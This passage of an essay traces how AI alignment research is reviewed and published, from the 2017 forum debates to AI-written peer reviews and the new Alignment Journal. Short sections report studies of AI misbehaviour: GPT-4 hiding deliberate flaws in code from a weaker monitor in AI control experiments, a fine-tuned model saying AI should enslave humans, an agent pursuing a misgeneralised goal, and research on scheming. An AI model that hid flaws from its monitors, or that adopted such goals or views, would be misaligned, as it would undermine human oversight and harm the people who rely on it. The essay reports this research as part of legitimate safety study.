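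They argue that review takes up a great deal of scientists' time and delays results, while there is little evidence for its supposed benefits. Reviewers often disagree, and more prestigious journals retract more articles than less prestigious ones. Reviewers rarely catch fraud, because reading a paper is very different from repeating the work.

Heesen and Bright admit that two benefits of peer review are harder to dismiss. Review gives journalists and policymakers some assurance that at least one fairly impartial expert has approved a paper, and anonymous review may help unknown researchers find an audience. They count both as neutral because there is too little evidence to decide. This favors their conclusion, since the loss of these benefits could turn out to be large. They also doubt that their reform would make scientists less conformist, because anyone who wants recognition would still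 have to interest their peers. People who want votes on a forum have to do the same.

The statistician Leek once favoured reviewing papers only after publication, but he had changed his mind by the time he wrote *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn't ready* (2016). Under the existing system, somebody evaluates every submitted paper, even if the journal rejects it. If reviewing were voluntary, he expected busy academics to review only a few papers and readers to follow whoever was already popular. Junior researchers would also have reason to fear criticising senior ones in public, which is the downside of Wei Dai's point about reputation.

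Leek had some experimental evidence that review helps. In a simplified exercise, accuracy rose from 39% to 78% after people reviewed one another's solutions. Open review also led people to spend slightly more time reviewing than closed review did, which favours Wei Dai's position.

Heesen and Bright expect scientists to keep giving feedback out of curiosity, collegiality and a wish to use new results first. Scientists would no longer have a duty to read papers they had not chosen. Heesen and Bright see this as time saved, but Leek sees that duty as the main thing that makes the system work.

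A commenter under Wei Dai's post said that two anonymous reviewers had found important flaws in the commenter's paper. Each reviewer had to write several pages about the paper, and the commenter thought the same two people might have ignored it if it had simply been posted online.

### Four layers of conversation

Yudkowsky made a different objection to journals in "Four Layers of Intellectual Conversation", which he posted on Facebook in December 2016. He argued that a useful debate needs a thesis, a critique, a response to the critique and a counter-response. People who propose a thesis are more careful if they expect criticism. But critics are careful only if they expect a response, and responders are careful only if they expect someone to check whether they dealt with the criticism. Without a counter-response, weak responses go unchallenged, critics gain little from making good points,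 and the thesis gets less real scrutiny.

He thought journals usually record only the first three layers, except perhaps in analytic philosophy. He believed that in most fields the real argument takes place at conferences and on mailing lists. He praised the transhumanist lists of the 1990s, where people hesitated to say something foolish because the economist Robin Hanson might refute it.

A later essay on LessWrong praised the argument but pointed out that it gave no example of the four layers succeeding, and offered a dispute in psychology as one. In 1996 John Bargh and his collaborators reported that students walked more slowly after solving a puzzle with words related to old age. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment. They found the effect when the experimenter expected it, but not when the experimenter did not know the hypothesis. Bargh replied on his blog that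 his original experimenter had not known the hypothesis either, and that the new study used too many words about old age. Commenters and some of Doyen's co-authors answered that his post was inaccurate, and that a robust effect would survive such small changes.

The dispute led the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to write to researchers in the area urging more rigorous studies. It also supports a mixed system better than a purely online one, because the first two stages were scientific papers reporting experiments, and the quicker exchange that followed was on blogs. The comments under Bargh's post now seem to be lost. When a blog that had copied Yudkowsky's own essay closed, the essay survived only because someone had archived the page. In *Waste papers*, Aaronson thought that serious researchers could make online discussions as reliable as papers, and hoped that permanently archived discussions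 would replace papers altogether, which can only work if forums preserve them.

The essay's writer objected that Yudkowsky had not explained why the process should stop at four layers, when the fourth could need checking too. The writer tentatively suggested that people cannot keep track of many more layers, so four feels like unlimited scrutiny.

The other problem was that Yudkowsky counted one of his examples as a debate without a fourth layer, when it did have one. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had proposed machines that would build things from individual atoms. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that their arms would be too thick and sticky, and Drexler and his colleagues answered that living cells already contain tiny machines that build molecules. Smalley then replied that biology cannot work with the materials that technology uses. This reply was the fourth layer, but it missed the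 point, since Drexler had mentioned cells only to show that the obstacle was not fundamental. Having four layers therefore does not guarantee a good debate.

Conference review can also have more layers than Yudkowsky acknowledged. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors had a week to answer their reviews. The reviewers then discussed the paper and could exchange further comments with the authors. The conference later published the reviews of accepted papers but kept those of rejected papers private unless the authors chose otherwise, so other researchers often could not learn from that criticism.

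### Why publish papers at all?

Members of LessWrong had argued about papers well before 2017. In 2012 the contributor Alyssa Vance posted a list of reasons why she thought academic papers were a terrible place to discuss "friendly AI", an early term for aligned AI. She wrote that papers take months or years to appear, few people read them, and many are inaccessible outside universities. She also thought that academia rewards conformity and that its reviewers are strict and bad at their job.

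Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), agreed that most of the discussion happened outside papers. He had just had a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky and two other researchers that covered more than a 20-page paper could. But he said papers also served to attract capable people, including some who had come to the subject through Nick Bostrom's articles. Writing them also forced people to be clear and to cite earlier work. He thought that every other paragraph in a long online debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, by contrast, could mean five different things.

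Vance replied that a blog post can also be clear and well referenced. She had also heard of a graduate student who spent hundreds of hours over a year getting one paper accepted. Muehlhauser answered that the student's career depended on publishing in particular journals. His own staff could give up on any journal that demanded pointless revisions, so they could use peer review without most of its pressure. That is a weaker position than Yudkowsky's later complaint that fitting a mainstream venue had spoiled the interruptibility paper.

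Muehlhauser also defended peer review as a filter against cranks. He said that famous scientists receive several supposed unifications of physics every month, and that asking whether the writer bothered to pass peer review is a useful way to choose what to read. Wei Dai's filter does not help these scientists, because they do not follow the forum and have no reason to trust its votes.

### Status and grant money

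Slepnev thought the argument about filtering overlooked why people do research. He admitted that he wanted status in return for his ideas, and that posting something and getting no response was very discouraging. Publications and citations can provide status, and so can a lively forum with respected members, but he thought LessWrong was no longer such a forum. He wanted a funnel from popular writing to serious research, in which academic credibility would play a large part.

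Wei Dai replied that status had been a significant motive for him too, but he feared that rewarding publication would bring in academia's bad incentives. The community could try to credit only papers that led to something useful, such as research that would not otherwise have happened. However, this is hard to judge, while counting papers and citations is easy. The people who designed academia's rewards had not intended the problems that followed, and many academics had noticed these problems but could not fix them. He thought a community could pick up academic habits just by getting close to them, and might then be unable to drop them. Without a reliable way to reward only the useful papers, he preferred not to reward publication at all.

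One reply was that this would not happen as long as people who cared about the real goal ran and funded MIRI. Wei Dai answered that funders might struggle to judge progress without papers and citations, and move their money to academics who had plenty of both. MIRI might then have to become more academic to compete.

Another commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy could set up a mailing list for academics and award grants based on the discussions there. Wei Dai thought that online discussion worked partly because no money depended on it, and that grants would make it political. This limits his own claim for forums, because funders cannot replace peer review with votes if those votes are a good guide only while nothing important depends on them. He recommended supporting several institutions with different cultures instead, so that they would not all have the same blind spots.

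### AI-written reviews and submissions

Wei Dai made his claim about cranks before AI could write fluent technical prose. A reader in 2017 could often dismiss a bad submission because it was badly written or ignored earlier work. Language models can now supply good grammar, technical terms and references for almost any idea, so a reader has to follow the argument to find its flaws. LessWrong is no better protected against this than a conference, since anyone can write a submission for either.

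Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that one AI conference, AAAI, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. Graduate students and other junior researchers do much of the work in peer review without pay.

Many peer reviewers now leave some or all of their reviewing to AI. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, checked all 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. It classified 21% as fully AI-written and found signs of AI use in more than half. Such detectors make mistakes, and *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that some clearly AI-written reviews escaped detection.

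Bans do not stop reviewers from using AI. At ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI and others to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI anyway. The policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. That is reassuring about limited AI help, but neither policy allowed reviewers to hand over the whole job, so the result does not show what happens when they do.

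AI reviews can also be better than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared them with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. AAAI had already added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review in 2026.

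An AI system can read every paper, including those that no person chooses to read, which weakens Leek's objection to voluntary reviewing. A forum could also use one to find good posts that have no votes. But thirty copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would not be the thirty independent readers that Wei Dai's filter needs.

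## Where has alignment research been done and published since 2017?

Much of the best-known alignment research now comes from AI companies and non-profits rather than from universities or forums. These organizations usually post their work as preprints (papers made public before any formal review) and discuss it on forums and social media. The main machine learning conferences, which used to accept almost no safety papers, now accept hundreds a year.

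### Who writes the papers?

No count covers every kind of institution and every kind of publication. The most recent count, a 2026 LessWrong post titled *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019 by their titles and abstracts. The model counted a paper as AI safety if it dealt with misalignment or the dangers of the most advanced systems, and put work on fairness or factual accuracy in other categories. The AI safety category is still broader than alignment, since it includes research on resisting attacks and some research on policy.

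By that definition, the three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. The writers also looked for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. They found one for 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 papers they could check in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from outside the organisations that people in the 2017 debate worked for or hoped to fund. The writers think they missed about a tenth of affiliations, which is too few to change that. They did not sort the other 804 papers by type of institution, so their count does not show how many came from universities.

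In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared university and company research directly. They counted 795 papers from six American universities and 383 from five large AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025. The count includes any research meant to make generative AI safer or more reliable, before or after its release, but excludes non-profits and all other universities. The companies had more influence than these totals suggest, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities.

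The totals depend heavily on the definition. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which covers a narrower range of technical work and counts only what companies released as papers, includes 80 papers. *AI safety*, a statistics page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists 11,829 articles between 2019 and 2024 with American authors alone. Carnegie Mellon University has the most of any institution, with 646, about twice as many as Microsoft.

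It has also become harder to say who is inside academia. *What holds AI safety together*, a study by social science PhD students, mapped co-authorship across 200 well-known safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The leading companies produced the most papers per institution but collaborated less with others, while universities were at the centre of the network. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across these papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to connect the rest. Many of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

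Readers objected that 200 hand-picked papers was a small sample. One also suggested that training fellowships could make universities look more central than they are. MATS, the largest of these programmes, pairs new researchers with mentors, many of whom work at companies or non-profits. A fellow who is also a student may list their university on a paper even if the university had little to do with it. In "How much of ML research is about AI safety", MATS led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation listed.

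Of the 2,328 safety papers the conferences accepted over the whole period, 657 were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Only 27 were on agent foundations, the theoretical study of ideal agents, which includes UDT. Researchers in agent foundations have mostly published on forums.

### The Alignment Forum

The main forum for alignment research, the AI Alignment Forum, opened about a year after the Facebook debate. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum*, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. A test version appeared in July 2018, and the official launch followed on 29 October. Pablo (2022), who edited an earlier version of the entry, quotes the founders, who wanted a place where researchers from many organisations could coordinate and newcomers could learn. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested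 in a conference or a journal, but the internet had given them a better option.

This was close to Wei Dai's position, except that Alignment Forum members have to earn the trust of existing members, usually by first posting good alignment work on LessWrong, which anyone can join. According to Transformer, the forum's moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Even a professor with a strong publication record is not admitted automatically. This requirement keeps out cranks, but it also means that the members who judge new work were chosen by people who already agreed on what good work looks like.

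### How four results became known

The histories of four well-known results show how work now moves between forums, preprints and peer review. All four succeeded, so they cannot show how often good work goes unnoticed.

| Result | First public | Peer-reviewed publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralisation | June 2019 (idea), May 2021 (experiments) | ICML, July 2022 | 37 months from the idea, 14 from the experiments |
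| Direct preference optimisation | May 2023 | NeurIPS, December 2023 | 7 months |
| AI control | December 2023 | ICML, July 2024 | 7 months |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | ICML, July 2025; *Nature*, January 2026 | 5 and 11 months |

Goal misgeneralisation began as a forum idea. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which appeared on the Alignment Forum and as a preprint, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors warned that a trained system could end up with a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues later demonstrated something similar in a simple video game. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, co-authored the conference paper. The idea took three years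 to reach a conference, but for two of those years there was no experiment to submit.

Direct preference optimisation came from Stanford University. Developers often trained one model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to give answers that the first model scored highly. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could skip the first model and train the language model directly, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. By October 2023, two months before the researchers presented the method at a conference, the company Hugging Face had used it to build a model called Zephyr. Yudkowsky would probably not count this as alignment progress, since the method still relies on people being able to tell which answer is better.

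Redwood Research, a non-profit, proposed AI control, the study of how to use a capable model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote programs and sometimes tried to hide a deliberate flaw in them. A weaker model, which the researchers trusted, checked the programs, and people inspected a few of the most suspicious ones.

Research on emergent misalignment is the clearest example of work that crosses institutions. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. Betley and the senior author, Owain Evans, worked at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley. Their co-authors included researchers at University College London, the University of Toronto and Warsaw University of Technology. OpenAI published a follow-up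 study in June 2025, a month before the team presented its work at the ICML conference and seven months before it published in *Nature*.

In the three most recent cases, peer review came within about seven months and did not delay anyone who wanted to use the work. It had more effect on who heard about the work, because a paper in *Nature* reaches scientists and journalists who would never read the Alignment Forum.

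### Speed and isolation

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for deception, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. He compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years in the rest of the world. This delay is a good reason to share results before peer review, and preprints have largely solved the problem by letting researchers do so. Academics in machine learning post them too, and Adam Gleave of the non-profit FAR.AI said people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference.

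Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, pointed out that writing a paper also takes time. Researchers who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they cannot spare it. A forum post is quicker to write, though partly because nobody requires its author to review earlier work.

In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Lack of time is a reasonable excuse, and Armstrong's experience with the interruptibility paper suggests people can learn the style. The first reason is more worrying, because Wei Dai's case for open discussion depended on many specialists seeing a piece of work, including ones its author had never met.

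Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, have complained about one result of this isolation. They say newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact computations behind a model's behaviour, ignore mainstream academic work and so reinvent existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in a 2024 paper that some of their colleagues had taken up mechanistic interpretability anyway, partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. These academics know the older methods, so their arrival should reduce the reinvention. It also suggests that money and student demand can move academics into a subject quite quickly.

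Isolation can also lead a group to believe its own results too easily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into them. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in scheming research, including weak controls and a habit of describing models as if they had human motives. They noted that a small, close group of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers, and that many of these authors already expected very powerful AI soon. They still took the risk seriously and wanted better experiments. Their criticism is a reason to check the findings, which outside reviewers with no stake in the conclusion are well placed to do.

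The field also depends on very few funders, so a researcher who disagrees with the priorities of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has few other funders to apply to. Of the conference papers, 120 credit Coefficient Giving, and 10 credit the next most credited philanthropic funder. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024.

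Researchers who move to companies face different pressures. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before release, and that most of their comments were about how the work would look. Researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about the benefits of AI were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with problems such as persuasion, misinformation or use in medicine and finance, where bad results could hurt sales. That fits the former employees' accounts, but the share at universities was only slightly higher, at 6%, so commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers outside the companies also lack data on how people use the companies' products.

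### Yudkowsky's and MIRI's later verdicts

MIRI moved away from both papers and forums in November 2018, when it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly to avoid helping people build more powerful AI. Two years later it reported that this research had largely failed, and Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue as before. Because MIRI had kept the details private, outsiders could not judge whether it had given up too early or too late.

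Yudkowsky was just as critical of everyone else. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long LessWrong post, he wrote that the field was making no real progress on the problems that could kill everyone, and would not be able to recognise such progress if it happened. He thought most researchers chose problems that let them appear to succeed and publish a paper. He also doubted that paying brilliant people from other fields to switch to alignment would help.

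He had made almost the same complaint about academia in 2017, but many of the people he was now criticising worked at companies and non-profits. Wei Dai had feared that bad incentives would spread in this way. MIRI's own failure is harder to explain by incentives, because its researchers did not need publications or academic grants, but it fits Bensinger's view that these problems are hard for everyone.

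In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that MIRI would prioritize policy and public communication. Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and called for an international halt to developing more powerful AI. Many alignment researchers are less pessimistic. The verdict depends on Yudkowsky's view of which problems matter, and neither a conference award nor a paper in *Nature* would count as progress by his standard.

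### The Alignment Journal

An earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, said that researchers who only posted preprints or wrote on the Alignment Forum struggled to get detailed feedback. One commenter, who had published in physics, doubted that peer review would help, because the only useful comment they had ever received from a reviewer was about a typo in an equation.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it had opened for submissions on 22 October 2026. In an earlier post on the journal, its founders wrote that traditional journals were slow, expensive and unfamiliar with alignment. They thought machine learning conferences were faster but too focused on short-term performance gains, and reliant on rushed, poorly motivated reviewers. They considered forums faster still, but said only the most popular posts got close attention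 from experts.

The founders' main remedy is to pay reviewers. They expected to offer roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and suggested the following rates as a starting point:

| Part of the payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base | $100, plus $20 per page |
| Excellent review | Double the base |
| Early review | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the public summary | $300 |

An adequate review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early would earn $1,200, or $1,500 with the summary. At these rates, reviewers earn much more for quality than for speed, if editors can recognise quality. The founders thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

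The founders had tried a simpler version for the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, where reviewers could earn up to $500. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply after the conference. The founders could not tell whether this was because the payments did not cover later replies or because the deadline had passed.

Each accepted paper appears with a summary in which a reviewer explains its strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. Reviewers are anonymous while they discuss a paper, but the journal plans to name them by default if it accepts the paper. Authors must post a preprint, and the journal lists papers under review on its website so that specialists can volunteer to review them. This partly resembles Wei Dai's filter, because an expert unknown to the editors can find a paper and offer to assess it.

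The Alignment Journal has a narrow scope. Under the September 2026 plans for the journal, a paper's main claim should still matter if one deleted "any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The editors want theorems, precise conceptual arguments and negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea. They turn away benchmarks and most tests of particular models. They welcome decision theory and agent foundations, so the journal could suit the kind of work that appeared on LessWrong before 2017 and that conferences still rarely accept. It would suit much of the experimental work at AI companies less well, although the editors welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in leading models.

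The eight senior editors come from both sides of the 2017 debate. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Andrew Saxe of University College London and Benjamin Van Roy, who is a professor at Stanford and leads a team at Google DeepMind. Kosoy, who in 2017 wanted more mathematical results to attract computer scientists, is also a senior editor, as is Daniel Murfet, who left a permanent university post in mathematics to run research at Timaeus, an alignment organisation. Aaronson is on the advisory board, as is Paul Christiano, who helped develop the use of human feedback to train AI models.

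When submissions opened, the Alignment Journal's home page showed four papers under review and none published. One of the four presents a mathematical version of Goodhart's law, about when optimising an imperfect measure of human values leads to catastrophe. The papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Because the journal had only just opened, these figures are little evidence of whether payment works.

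The founders expect some problems with paying reviewers. Reviewers might argue over how editors rate their work, or feel that favourable reviews pay better. Editors might favour their friends, and other academics might see the payments as a way for researchers to take charitable money for themselves. Some government employees cannot accept payment, so the journal plans to let them direct the money to a charity. Anonymous reviewers could still unfairly block a good paper, because the journal names reviewers only if it accepts the paper.

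The founders have also warned that the project could fail by wasting researchers' time or becoming a bottleneck where people compete for status. They have promised to publish figures on how long reviews take and how satisfied authors are, and to continue only if researchers find the journal useful.
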